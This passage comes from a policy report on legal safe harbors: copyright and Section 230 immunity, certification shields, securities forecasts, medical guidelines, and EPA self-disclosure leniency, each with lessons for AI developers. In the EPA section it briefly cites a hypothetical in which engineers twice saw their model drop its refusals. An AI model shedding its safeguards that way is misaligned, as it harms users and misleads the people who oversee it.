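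An earlier lawsuit by the music company BMG had revealed how the policy worked in practice. For years Cox's staff routinely reconnected subscribers soon after cutting them off, and let them start again with a clean record. When Cox ended that practice in 2012, it also largely stopped cutting subscribers off at all, going from about 15 terminations a month to fewer than one. Cox also set its systems to delete every notice from BMG's agent unread. Miller Johnson's *Tricky Business* (2025) mentions that an executive openly defied the DMCA. In *BMG v. Cox* (2018), a federal appeals court held that Cox had not reasonably implemented its policy and could not use the safe harbor.

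Cox's written policy would have satisfied anyone who read only the policy. No agency inspects repeat-infringer policies, so Cox's actual practice became known because BMG sued and its lawyers obtained Cox's internal records. The threat of liability thus gave providers a reason to want the safe harbor and gave copyright owners a way to check whether a provider qualified for it.

The penalty for losing the safe harbor looked severe at first. In 2019 a jury found Cox liable to Sony and other music companies for willful infringement of 10,017 works and awarded slightly less than $100,000 for each, or $1 billion in all. The jury could have awarded anything from about $7.5 million, the statutory minimum for that many works, to about $1.5 billion, the maximum. A provider weighing the cost of a real policy in 2013 would have had trouble knowing which of these figures to plan for.

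### What reason to comply remains after *Cox v. Sony*?

On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court threw out the verdict, with all nine justices agreeing that Cox was not liable. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is responsible for its users' infringement only if it intended them to infringe. Copyright owners can prove this intent only by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or that its service has no substantial lawful use. A provider is therefore not liable merely because it continues to serve subscribers it knows are infringing.

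Sony had argued that Section 512 would be pointless if providers had no liability for ignoring repeat infringers. Thomas replied that the DMCA only creates defenses, and that failing to qualify for one does not make anyone liable. His reading fits the ordinary meaning of a safe harbor. *Getting Online Copyright Right* defends the outcome on similar grounds, arguing that lower courts had wrongly mixed the safe harbor's conditions into the separate question of who is liable.

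Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, reached the same result on narrower grounds. Cox knew only that someone using a given connection had infringed, who might be anyone in the household or a neighbor with the Wi-Fi password, so she did not think anyone could infer that Cox meant to help. But she warned that the majority's rule "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence". Nova Southeastern University's *Supreme Court Sends DMCA Safe Harbor to the Dustbin* reports that Cox's lawyer had agreed at oral argument that the safe harbor would not "do anything at all" under such a rule.

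If an access provider now expects to pay almost nothing for its subscribers' infringement, the safe harbor saves it almost nothing, while a serious repeat-infringer policy still loses it paying customers. Access providers have therefore largely lost their reason to meet the conditions of Section 512, which have not changed since 1998.

Copyright owners acted as though they agreed. Within weeks the major labels dropped their suits against Verizon and Altice. Potential damages in the Altice case alone were more than $1.6 billion, according to TorrentFreak's *Record Labels Drop Piracy Lawsuits Against Altice and Verizon*. By September, the provider RCN had told a New Jersey court that rightsholders had dismissed every other case of this kind against an internet provider, Van der Sar reports in *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels' 'Last' Piracy Liability Lawsuit*. That is RCN's own account,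 and one related case, against its sister company Grande, was still formally open because Grande wanted a formal ruling in its favor.

Ochoa expects hosts, by contrast, to keep their takedown procedures, because they may be directly liable for copies on their own servers even if they did not intend to infringe. They may also face vicarious liability, which applies to a firm that profits directly from infringement it could have stopped. The *Cox* ruling did not change either kind of liability, and Section 512 protects against both. A site that sells advertising next to pirated videos therefore still risks liability and has a reason to qualify for Section 512's protection.

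We don't yet know whether providers have relaxed their enforcement. Shira Perlmutter, who heads the Copyright Office, told a Senate subcommittee in May that the ruling had "altered the incentives for online service providers to take steps to curb infringement", according to Complete Music Update's *This may be the "moment" to rewrite copyright law* (2026). Bercu (2026), in *The Register of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony*, answers that the decision did not tell providers to ignore infringement. A lawyer interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *Cox's Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners* did not expect a "material shift" in enforcement, partly because Thomas had counted Cox's warnings and suspensions in its favor. These are all predictions, and a count of the accounts that providers closed before and after March 2026 would be much better evidence.

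Congress could restore the old incentive by writing a broader liability rule into the Copyright Act, or it could make some of the DMCA's conditions compulsory. The Congressional Research Service lists both options. *Testimony of Shira Perlmutter* (2026) also supports letting courts order providers to block foreign piracy sites without deciding whether the provider is liable. PYMNTS's *Tech Vs. Copyright Script Gets a Rewrite* (2026) reports that two sponsors of rival site-blocking bills had begun drafting a joint bill. A blocking order works whatever the liability rules are, but it covers only the sites a court has named, so it gives a provider no reason to look for others.

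### Why Congress shielded services that moderate

Section 230 came out of two defamation cases. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a company sued over a newsletter that an outside contractor had published on CompuServe, an early online service. CompuServe did not review the newsletter before it appeared. A federal judge compared the service to a bookstore or newsstand, which is liable for a defamatory publication only if it knew or had reason to know of the defamation. CompuServe won because it neither knew nor had reason to know.

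*Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995) arose after an anonymous user of the online service Prodigy accused a brokerage firm of fraud. Prodigy, which marketed itself to families, had rules on what users could post, used software to screen for offensive words, and appointed volunteers to enforce the rules. A New York judge decided that this editorial control made Prodigy a publisher, like a newspaper, which can be liable for what it prints without any special showing that it knew of the defamation.

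Prodigy was therefore worse off for trying to keep its boards clean than a service that did not look at what its users posted. A sensible lawyer would have advised Prodigy to fire the volunteers and switch off the software, or to check every post before it appeared, which was hardly possible even with the traffic of 1995.

Congress responded with two protections. The first is the 26-word sentence Goldman counted, under which no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of material someone else provides. The second protects services that, in good faith, remove material they consider objectionable. Together they let a service screen everything, some things or nothing, without that choice making it liable for what remains.

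*Zeran v. America Online* (1997) settled what would happen once somebody complained. Days after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, an unknown person posted advertisements on America Online for T-shirts with jokes about the attack, and gave the telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Zeran received a flood of abuse and death threats. He complained to the company repeatedly, but new posts kept appearing. He argued that even a newsstand is liable once it knows it is selling defamatory material.

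The federal appeals court rejected his claim. It reasoned that if a complaint created liability, a service would have to investigate every complaint quickly or delete the post to be safe, and most would delete. The court also noted that a service that investigated and screened its own boards would learn of defamatory posts more often and so be liable more often. Liability based on notice would therefore have exposed services to more liability for moderating, as *Stratton Oakmont* had.

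Both of the court's predictions look reasonable given what happened in copyright, where Congress chose a rule based on notice and knowledge. Services there remove material on doubtful complaints, and Karim's report shows how checking what is on a service can create evidence against the firm that runs it. But *Zeran* also removed the legal pressure to take down harmful posts. America Online would have owed Zeran nothing even if it had read each of his complaints and decided to leave the posts up.

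| | Section 512 | Section 230 |
|---|---|---|
| Service never looks | Keeps its shield until it receives a notice or knows of specific infringement | Keeps its shield |
| Service looks, and removes what it finds | Keeps its shield | Keeps its shield |
| Service looks, and leaves what it finds | Loses its shield for that material | Keeps its shield |
| Service ignores a valid complaint | Loses its shield for that material | Keeps its shield |

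The table leaves out the other conditions of Section 512, such as the repeat-infringer policy. It also leaves out the exceptions to Section 230, which has never covered copyright claims or federal crimes.

### The argument over Section 230

Defenders credit Section 230 with making search engines, social media and review sites possible. Reason makes the moral argument that a person who defames someone on Facebook should answer for it, and Facebook should not. Defenders also note that the large platforms have removed huge amounts of lawful but unpleasant material since 1996, though no statute required it. The platforms did so because advertisers do not want their products next to it and most users do not want to see it. Congress hoped for roughly this behavior when it overturned the *Stratton Oakmont* result.

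The critics' best evidence comes from services that had no such commercial reason to moderate. Backpage, a classified advertising website, made most of its money from advertisements for commercial sex. In 2016 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by three young women who said that traffickers had sold them through the site as minors. The court accepted that they had made a serious case on the facts but held that Section 230 barred it. A Senate investigation reported the next year that Backpage had automatically deleted words suggesting a child's age from advertisements before publishing them, so its screening served to hide the problem.

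Neither side can show what would have happened under another rule. Section 230 took effect across the United States at once, so there is no obvious group of American services without the shield to compare, and the web was growing at the time for many other reasons. The industry's success is consistent both with the view that immunity was essential and with the view that a conditional shield would have done just as well. Section 512's conditional shield somewhat supports the second view, since the same companies grew under it too. But Section 512 concerns copyright, where an owner can usually point to a particular work, and a service may find it much harder to judge whether an insult is true.

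### What followed when Congress withdrew part of the immunity

In response to Backpage, Congress passed the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA) in 2018. The law made it a federal crime to run an online platform with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution, and it removed Section 230 as a defense to certain state prosecutions and to civil suits by trafficking victims. Opponents feared that services would respond by banning whole categories of speech or by avoiding learning what their users were doing.

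Some services did close sections of their sites. Craigslist withdrew its personal advertisements within days of Congress passing the bill, saying it could not take the risk without endangering its other services. For a general site, a section that brought in little money was not worth even a small chance of prosecution, so Craigslist removed the lawful advertisements along with the unlawful ones.

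The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined the law three years later. GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021) found that federal prosecutors had brought charges for the new crime only once, because it was new and they had succeeded with older laws. One victim had sued for damages under FOSTA's civil provision, and Filter, a news site, reports that a judge dismissed the case in March 2021.

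GAO also found that it had become harder for investigators to gather evidence. Techdirt's *As Everyone Rushes To Change Section 230, New GAO Report Points Out* (2021) quotes GAO attributing this to platforms moving overseas, complicated payment systems, and the growing use of social media and dating sites in the sex trade. A large American website that answers subpoenas can be a useful source of tips, even if it does harm in other ways. If GAO's account is right, the law made detection harder, which is the opposite of what Congress wanted.

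It is uncertain how much of this was due to FOSTA. Federal authorities seized Backpage in April 2018, the month FOSTA became law, and GAO attributes the disruption of the market to the two events together. The seizure relied on older criminal laws, against which Section 230 had never been a defense, and it would probably have sent Backpage's users to other sites even without FOSTA. Craigslist's decision is better evidence that FOSTA itself had an effect, because of its timing and the company's own explanation.

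Brookings' *The politics of Section 230 reform* calls FOSTA a cautionary tale and cites studies suggesting that the loss of these websites pushed sex workers into more dangerous conditions on the street. The same timing problem affects those studies, since Backpage was among the sites lost. Gretta Goodwin, the GAO official responsible for the report, told Filter that it might be premature to call the law useless after three years. A rarely used penalty may still deter people, but the small number of prosecutions cannot show whether this one did, because there would be very few whether the law deterred everyone or prosecutors ignored it.

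FOSTA suggests that narrowing legal immunity will not by itself make firms look harder for a danger. A service that faces new liability may find it cheaper to close the risky section or leave the country than to investigate its users.

### Does Section 230 cover what an AI system writes?

Section 230 covers only information that somebody else provides. Anyone "responsible, in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information counts as a provider and gets no protection for it. A chatbot's answer does not come from another user the way a Facebook post does, so Reason, which generally supports Section 230, treats the chatbot as the speaker. A developer might argue that the answer derives from the user's prompt and from other people's writing in the training data.

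Trial courts have so far seemed to distinguish between AI that removes content and AI that helps compose it. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* describes *Ryan v. X* (2024), in which a federal court in California found that a platform keeps its protection when it uses generative AI to moderate users' posts. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) and *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), the same court indicated that a platform may lose the protection if its AI tools enhance or rewrite advertisements.

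These rulings do not settle much. *Bouck* came at an early stage, when the judge had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) points out that it does not bind other courts and that the appeals court may never endorse it. But courts are moving in a fairly consistent direction. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) notes that they seem increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI, at least when defendants seek early dismissal. Goldman, in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, complains that judges in other kinds of case have also begun to deny immunity to services that merely "shape" content. That test is so broad that an AI developer would find it difficult to keep immunity under it.

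Developers have relied on Section 230 less than one might expect. Fortune (2025) reported that Character.AI had tried several defenses in the Florida suit over a teenager's suicide, but had not claimed Section 230. The case settled in January 2026 without testing that defense. Senator Josh Hawley proposed in 2023 to exclude generative AI from the statute expressly, but courts may decide that it is excluded even without such a law. If they do, a developer facing the injured hospital patient could not rely on the 1996 statute and would have to ask legislators for a new safe harbor.

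## Do shields earned by certificates or published documents make firms safer?

Cox's written policy on repeat infringers looked adequate until BMG's lawyers found out how Cox's staff applied it. Several other safe harbors depend on something a firm can show, such as a certificate, a standard it follows or a warning it has published. They raise the same question of whether anyone compares the document with what the firm does.

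### Certified apps for children

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a 1998 US law, requires websites and apps aimed at children under 13 to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting their personal information. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law, can approve private programs that certify companies as compliant. Each program must have rules at least as protective as the FTC's and must independently assess its members. This safe harbor protects members from the regulator but not from lawsuits. When the FTC approved one of these programs in 2012, it explained that members would mostly face the program's own review and discipline instead of a formal FTC investigation.

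Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues (2018), in *Won't Somebody Think of the Children?*, ran 5,855 free Android apps for children on modified phones that recorded which data each app read and where the data went. Software tapped and swiped at random in each app for ten minutes. An app that sent location data in response to random taps could do the same when a child used it, so it could not have obtained a parent's consent first. About 57% of the apps appeared to break COPPA.

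The researchers also found 237 apps with a certificate from one of the seven approved programs. Of these, 24 (10.1%) sent location or contact details without consent, about double the rate among children's apps in general. About a third of the certified apps sent identifiers to advertising or analytics services whose terms prohibit their use in children's apps, compared with 19% of the full set.

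The programs differed a lot, however.

| Program | Certified apps tested | Sent location or contact details |
|---|---|---|
| CARU | 66 | 1 (2%) |
| PRIVO | 57 | 7 (12%) |
| ESRB | 43 | 1 (2%) |
| kidSAFE | 42 | 4 (10%) |
| TRUSTe | 24 | 10 (42%) |
| iKeepSafe | 4 | 1 (25%) |
| Aristotle | 1 | 0 |

Apps certified by CARU and ESRB did better than children's apps overall, about 5% of which sent such details. These two programs may have checked their members more carefully, or they may have attracted more careful companies. The samples are small, and TRUSTe's 24 apps came from only seven companies. Reyes and colleagues also caution that exemptions in COPPA might cover some of the apparent violations. They had to search the web for certified apps because five of the seven programs published no list of them.

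The certifiers could have found these problems themselves, since eight phones were enough to test about 1,000 apps a day. Reyes and colleagues suspect that many violations were unintentional, because developers often do not know what the advertising code in their apps collects. Certifiers could have told them by running this kind of test, but without it, developers had a certificate and no particular reason to check.

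In 2021 the FTC announced that it had removed Aristotle from its list of approved programs, the first removal in the two decades since the COPPA rule took effect. The FTC had warned Aristotle that it might not be monitoring its members sufficiently, and considered the reply inadequate. Aristotle withdrew after FTC staff said they would recommend revoking its approval. The FTC also pointed out that companies were paying the organizations that were supposed to police them, a problem discussed in a later section. The removal shows that the FTC could discipline a certifier, but such a rare penalty is a weak threat, given what Reyes and colleagues had found three years earlier.

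### Why careless firms may want a certificate most

Adverse selection occurs when an offer mainly attracts the people its maker least wants to attract. For example, people who expect to be ill have the most reason to buy health insurance. The same can happen with a certificate that protects firms from lawsuits.

Suppose a certificate costs $2 million in fees and paperwork and blocks all lawsuits. Without it, a careful developer expects to lose $1 million in court, and a careless one expects to lose $10 million. Only the careless developer has a reason to get the certificate. If the certifier demands real precautions, the certificate becomes more expensive for the careless developer, but the careful one still won't pay $2 million to save $1 million. The certifier may have hardly any applicants unless it can lower the cost for careful firms or offer them something else, such as more customers.

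TRUSTe also sold a privacy seal to ordinary websites for up to $7,999 a year. The seal reassured customers but did not protect a site from lawsuits. In 1999, the FTC had endorsed such seals as an alternative to comprehensive privacy regulation. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared certified and uncertified sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company he advised. SiteAdvisor's software gave each website its own email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads to check for spyware. Among roughly half a million popular sites, 5.4% of those with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy by these measures, compared with 2.5% of those without it.

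The difference remained when Edelman controlled for the sites' popularity, and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which had more ways to fail. A later version of the study, *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results* (2011), reports the same result.

TRUSTe relied mostly on what applicants said about themselves and on complaints from users. Edelman found that TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had not required any member to change anything as a result. In 2004 TRUSTe investigated Gratis Internet and found nothing wrong. A lawsuit by New York's attorney general later revealed that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users, which its privacy policy said it would not do.

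TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn its seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. Both accounts could be true, because if worse sites are more likely to apply, a certifier can improve every one of them and still have worse-than-average members. Edelman's comparison cannot show whether the seal made any site better or worse. TRUSTe's rules also did not limit how much email a site could send or what its downloads could contain, so a site could follow every rule and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. A liability shield based on this certificate would have covered conduct that TRUSTe never examined.

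A stricter seal, BBBOnLine, required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, a business association that handles consumer complaints, and to have a satisfactory record there. These checks seem to have kept bad sites out. Only 3 of the 287 BBBOnLine sites in the sample, or about 1%, were untrustworthy, although the rate could be below average by chance. But BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applications, and it eventually stopped accepting new ones. Edelman thinks it stopped because so few sites had chosen to take part.

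### Companies that certified themselves

European law restricted transfers of personal data to countries without adequate privacy protection. From 2000, the EU-US Safe Harbor agreement allowed an American company to receive such data if it self-certified to the US Department of Commerce that it followed seven privacy principles. The department then added the company to a public list.

*The US Safe Harbor* (2008), a study by the consultancy Galexia, covered all 1,597 entries on that list. Only 1,109 were current members, because other entries were duplicates or belonged to companies that had closed or failed to renew. Galexia then tested compliance with a single principle, which required companies to offer consumers an independent way to resolve disputes, and only 348 passed. Some that failed had no public privacy policy, and others named arbitrators who charged hundreds of dollars an hour.

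Another 206 organizations falsely claimed on their websites to be members. Private certifiers such as TRUSTe had vouched that 36 of them were members, though the certifiers could have checked the public list. These figures show that most companies failed even a condition that an outsider could check by reading their websites. They do not measure how often companies misused data, since a company without a suitable arbitrator may still handle data responsibly. Galexia's *EU/US Safe Harbor* (2013) found some improvement five years later, but still a high level of false claims and non-compliance.

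In *Schrems v. Data Protection Commissioner* (2015), the EU's highest court struck down the decision that had allowed these transfers, after the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems complained about Facebook sending his data to the United States. The court objected mainly to the US government's broad access to such data and to Europeans' lack of legal remedies, so it was not judging how companies behaved. But it also said that self-certification is reliable only with effective ways to detect and punish violations.

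### A shield that led companies to disclose more

The better evidence for shields comes from US securities law. Shareholders often sued companies whose forecasts turned out to be wrong, which gave executives a reason not to publish any. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects a company's statements about the future if the company identifies them as forward-looking and includes clear warnings that they are uncertain, according to a summary by de la Parra, Ramesh and Gaulin. Nobody has to approve the warnings in advance, but a court can examine them if shareholders sue.

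Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001), in *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward‐Looking Information*, studied 523 computer hardware, software and pharmaceutical companies. After the law passed, more of them published earnings and sales forecasts, and the average number of forecasts rose. The forecasts were about as accurate as before, so companies do not seem to have used their new protection to publish careless or inflated ones.

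The increase in forecasts was larger among companies that had faced a greater risk of being sued, as one would expect if the shield, rather than a general trend in the late 1990s, caused it. Two and a half years after the law passed, Rosen concluded in a law journal that it had "wholly failed" to encourage more disclosure, and argued that it mostly restated protections that judges had already developed. The counts by Johnson and colleagues are better evidence of whether disclosure increased, though they cover only a few industries.

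The shield also seems to have affected the warnings. According to *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (2007), companies at greater risk of a lawsuit published more cautionary language, updated it more from year to year and made it easier to read. They added warnings when their legal risk rose but did not remove them when it fell. Background liability therefore still influenced what companies wrote to earn the shield.

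Congress meant this shield to get companies to publish forecasts, which is easier than making a product safer. It restricted lawsuits over those same forecasts, and investors could compare each forecast with the company's later results. A frontier developer's safety report is much harder to check from outside, and publishing it does not make the model safer. The securities evidence therefore supports protecting developers from liability for what they disclose, as the narrow shield for test records does in the earlier worked example. It gives little support for letting disclosure excuse them from liability for injuries.

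### Doctors who follow guidelines

Some US states have tested shields for doctors who follow written guidelines. In the 1990s Maine gave participating doctors in four specialties an affirmative defense if they had followed the relevant guideline from a list of 22, which a committee made up mostly of doctors had selected. Mello and Kachalia (2016), in *Medical Malpractice*, report that five years into the project, insurers knew of only one claim in which a doctor had used the defense. Florida tried a similar shield for cesarean sections, but only 20% of obstetricians joined.

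Maine's shield had a small effect on care. Participating obstetricians improved more than others at following the guidelines on fetal distress, but their rate of cesarean sections fell no faster than elsewhere. Only one in five doctors said the project had changed how they practiced, and many said they already followed the guidelines. The evaluation did not measure whether mothers or babies were healthier.

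Kachalia and colleagues (2014), in *Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety*, estimated how a much broader shield would have affected malpractice claims in Oregon. They reviewed 266 claims from 2002 to 2009 and found that the shield would have changed the result in the doctor's favor in only 1% of them. According to Mello and Kachalia, the effect was small because guidelines existed for only about 15% of the situations in dispute, and doctors who had followed one usually won without a shield.

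The Oregon project also found that doctors had followed the guidelines in only half of the cases where one applied. Following them might have prevented the injury in about 4.5% of a larger set of 907 claims. This suggests that better compliance could make patients safer, but not that a shield would improve compliance. The doctors who ignored the guidelines did so even though following them would already have helped in court. Malpractice claims are also a poor sample of ordinary care, since they mostly concern treatment that ended badly.

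Whoever writes the standard also gains influence over the law. Mello and Kachalia warn that medical societies might weaken their guidelines if they knew that compliance would protect their members. This concern has some basis in *Adams v. Laboratory Corporation of America*, a malpractice case described in Hall's *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively* (2025). The court distrusted a set of guidelines because the group that wrote them had moved from science into "litigation policy" that served its own members.

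Hall defends a weaker protection approved in 2024 by the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence judges. Suppose a doctor follows an authoritative guideline and tells a low-risk patient that a mammogram every two years is enough, and the patient develops advanced breast cancer between scans. A jury may treat the guideline as sufficient evidence that the doctor took proper care, but the patient's experts can still persuade the jury that the doctor did not. Two plaintiffs' lawyers, Stewart and Peck, object that even this lets the medical profession set its own legal standard. Hall replies that malpractice law already judges doctors by what other competent doctors do.

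That reply would not help AI developers much. In an ordinary negligence case, a jury can decide that a whole industry's usual practice is careless. If developers wrote the standards for their own shield, they would gain a power over the law that most industries lack.

### Cybersecurity programs

Ohio applied the same idea to data breaches in its 2018 Data Protection Act, which gives a business an affirmative defense to certain tort claims if it maintains a cybersecurity program that meets recognized industry standards (Jones Day, 2018). Proving compliance in court is a more demanding check than a self-certified entry on a list, but it happens only after a breach.

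Other states have copied the law with variations. Connecticut's version protects a business only from punitive damages, and not if it was grossly negligent in failing to implement the security controls (Troutman Pepper, 2021). The National Law Review lists similar laws in Iowa, Oregon, Oklahoma and Texas, though the Texas law covers only businesses with fewer than 250 employees. Crowell & Moring note that some states instead limit damages or protect businesses from class actions.

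The law firm Quinn Emanuel points out that under Utah's 2021 version, a business loses the defense if it had actual notice of a threat to its data and did not act in reasonable time, and that threat led to the breach. The rule gives businesses a good reason to repair weaknesses they know about, but, like the knowledge rule in Section 512, it can also make looking for weaknesses riskier than not looking.

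Ohio's legislature expected its law to discourage some lawsuits and help courts dispose of others faster. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *New Ohio Law Leaves Residents Unprotected* argued that the law would deny compensation to victims and encourage a race to the bottom in security. No one seems to have published measurements showing whether either side was right, or whether Ohio's law or the laws modeled on it led businesses to improve their security. Counting reported breaches would not settle these questions, because a business with a better security program may also detect more breaches.

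A related kind of law requires businesses to notify people when a breach exposes their data. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (2023) found no effect on the number of breaches, whatever the type of firm, breach or law, and its estimates were precise enough to make a large effect unlikely. The study suggests that the states' standards were too inconsistent and that too little of the information reached the public. Compulsory disclosure did not by itself make firms more secure either.

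## Does leniency for self-reporting bring out serious problems?

Breach notification laws require a business to report its failures and give it nothing in return. Leniency programs instead offer violators a lower penalty for reporting themselves. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, violators report if they expect a larger penalty for staying silent. Regulators have made such offers for decades to polluters, pilots and price-fixing cartels, and researchers have studied what violators reported in response and whether any of it was serious.

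### What the EPA forgives

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted its Audit Policy in 1995 and revised it in 2000. The policy divides a fine into two parts. One is the economic benefit the firm gained by breaking the rule, for example by putting off buying a filter. The other is punishment, which the EPA calls the gravity-based penalty. A firm that meets nine conditions pays no gravity-based penalty. The EPA will also generally not recommend prosecuting the firm, though it may still recommend charges against individual managers.

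The EPA keeps the right to collect the economic benefit a firm gained by complying late. EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000) explains that firms would otherwise profit from the delay and could undercut competitors that had complied on time.

Suppose a chemical plant's internal audit finds a violation on March 1. The firm has 21 days, until March 22, to tell the EPA in writing, and 60 days, until April 30, to correct the violation and certify the correction, although it can ask for longer if the repair is complicated. It must also remedy any harm, take steps to prevent a recurrence and cooperate with the agency. A firm that finds a violation by chance, rather than through an audit or a compliance system, still gets 75% off the gravity-based penalty if it meets the other conditions.

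Under the EPA's rules, the 21-day disclosure period starts as soon as any employee knows enough that a prudent person would suspect a violation. A firm that is unsure should disclose and let the authorities decide. Under a similar rule for AI, the period might already have started, because the two engineers had twice seen their model drop its refusals.

Several kinds of violation do not qualify:

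- those that caused serious actual harm or may have presented "an imminent and substantial endangerment";
- those that repeat a similar violation at the same site within three years;
- those that break the terms of an earlier order or settlement;
- those that a government inspector, a plaintiff or a whistleblower reported first;
- those that the firm found through monitoring the law already required.

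The policy does not stop injured people from suing or withhold information from them. By August 2001, 26 states had gone further, passing laws that kept environmental audits out of court, gave immunity to firms that reported themselves, or did both. The EPA opposes such laws because they can deprive investigators and injured people of evidence. It gives firms only the weaker assurance that it will not ask for audit reports in order to start an investigation.

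### What firms confessed to

The EPA judged the policy a success, partly because about 670 organizations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities by October 1999. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) examined what kinds of violations were disclosed. They compared about 3,400 violations from the 137 cases the EPA had completed under the policy from 1994 to 1999 with more than 20,000 from its ordinary enforcement over the same years.

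Reporting and record-keeping failures made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations, compared with 17% of those the EPA found itself. Only about 290 disclosed violations were of any other kind, including actual pollution. The most common disclosed violation, at 58% of the total, was failing to notify authorities about hazardous substances on a site, a violation that hardly ever appeared in ordinary enforcement.

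One company's violations show how the totals could mislead. An EPA newsletter from March 1998 highlighted 600 violations at 314 facilities, but 511 of them were failures by the telephone company GTE to tell authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid.

A missing report can be serious, such as when firefighters need to know what is stored in a burning building. Pfaff and Sanchirico therefore also compared fines, using the amounts the EPA would have charged before any leniency. The average was $5,674 per disclosed violation, $17,800 for violations in the EPA's own administrative cases and $527,236 for those it took to court. The average was also lower for disclosed violations than for administrative ones under almost every individual law. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, for example, it was $9,672 for disclosed violations and $40,522 for administrative ones.

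The way the EPA reduces fines may explain much of this. A firm that reports itself still owes the economic benefit, while a firm that keeps quiet risks the whole fine. If only fines matter to it, it reports when

*gravity-based share of the fine > chance of escaping detection*

GTE had saved only $52,264 by not reporting its batteries, but faced a gravity-based penalty of $2.38 million. With a 10% chance of detection (an invented figure), silence would have cost it about $243,000 on average, so confessing was much cheaper. With the same chance of detection, a factory that had saved $1 million by not replacing its pollution controls and faced a gravity-based penalty of another $1 million would lose $1 million by confessing and $200,000 on average by staying silent. Leniency of this kind is therefore most attractive for violations that saved the firm little money. A developer that had skipped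 an expensive safety test would be in the factory's position.

Pfaff and Sanchirico had data on the economic benefit in only seven other cases, and in five of them it was 2% or less of the fine. That fits the explanation but does not prove it. They also suggest that violations of reporting rules may be cheaper to find, that firms may confess to minor violations to distract the EPA from major ones, and that confessing to illegal emissions exposes a firm to more risk of private lawsuits than confessing to a missing form.

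The policy's conditions are another likely reason. A factory that must monitor its emissions by law gets no leniency for violations the monitor detects, so many pollution violations were never eligible. The condition is partly sensible, because it does not reward a firm for monitoring it had to do anyway. But an AI law that copied it and also required safety tests would give no leniency for anything those tests found.

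None of this shows that firms failed to look for serious problems. Some may have found leaks and repaired them without telling anyone, which would protect the environment without adding to the EPA's count. Pfaff and Sanchirico's proposal to lower fines for firms that have investigated could cover these firms too, because it does not require disclosure.

### Whether inspections prompt disclosure

Firms have more reason to report their own violations if they think they will be caught anyway. In a 1995 survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, more than 90% of the companies that audited themselves said one reason was to find violations before government inspectors did. More than half said they would audit more in exchange for lower penalties.

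*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) examined disclosures under the Audit Policy and found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had recently experienced enforcement, such as an inspection, or if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. This suggests that a credible threat and a promise of leniency both increase reporting.

Stretesky's *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* found no evidence that inspections and enforcement made companies more likely to use the policy. It compared 551 companies that disclosed a violation between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that were caught breaking environmental law in the same period and had not used the policy. Larger companies were more likely to disclose, and the disclosures again tended to concern reporting rather than emissions or permits.

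The choice of comparison group may explain the disagreement. Inspectors find many of the companies that get caught, so a sample of those companies will overrepresent inspected ones. If inspections also push other companies to disclose, both the caught and the disclosing companies will have had many inspections, and the effect on disclosure will be hard to see. Short and Toffel's result therefore seems the better guide to whether a facility becomes more willing to report its own violations soon after an inspection.

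Few facilities reported their own violations in any case. In 2005, about 1,500 did so under the policy, while the EPA inspected or evaluated about 21,000 and regulated about 1.1 million. From 1995 to 2020, nearly 28,000 facilities reported violations under the policy, according to EHS Daily Advisor's *A Look at EPA's Audit Policy and Voluntary Self-Disclosure*.

### Whether disclosers did better afterwards

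Reporting a minor violation could still be useful if it identified firms that were policing themselves well, because inspectors could then spend their time on other firms. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that regulators did shift their attention away from firms that disclosed violations. Those firms went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance, so the lighter treatment seemed justified on average.

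This does not show that disclosure caused the improvement. Hiring a good environmental manager could lead a firm both to report its violations and to improve. The result is also an average, and a 2008 draft of the study found improvement at facilities with clean records but no evidence of it at those with poor records.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel tracked industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities that promised to police themselves were more likely to do so if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to do so if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment or had a history of poor compliance.

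Lighter inspection also gives firms a reason to confess to trivial violations. Stafford's *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing* found that hazardous waste facilities that disclosed violations faced fewer inspections later, and raised the possibility that some disclosures might be strategic. Toffel and Short's results suggest that most disclosers were not acting strategically. But a regulator would be unwise to relax its inspections of a firm with a bad record because the firm had reported filing a few forms late.

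### Why pilots report to NASA

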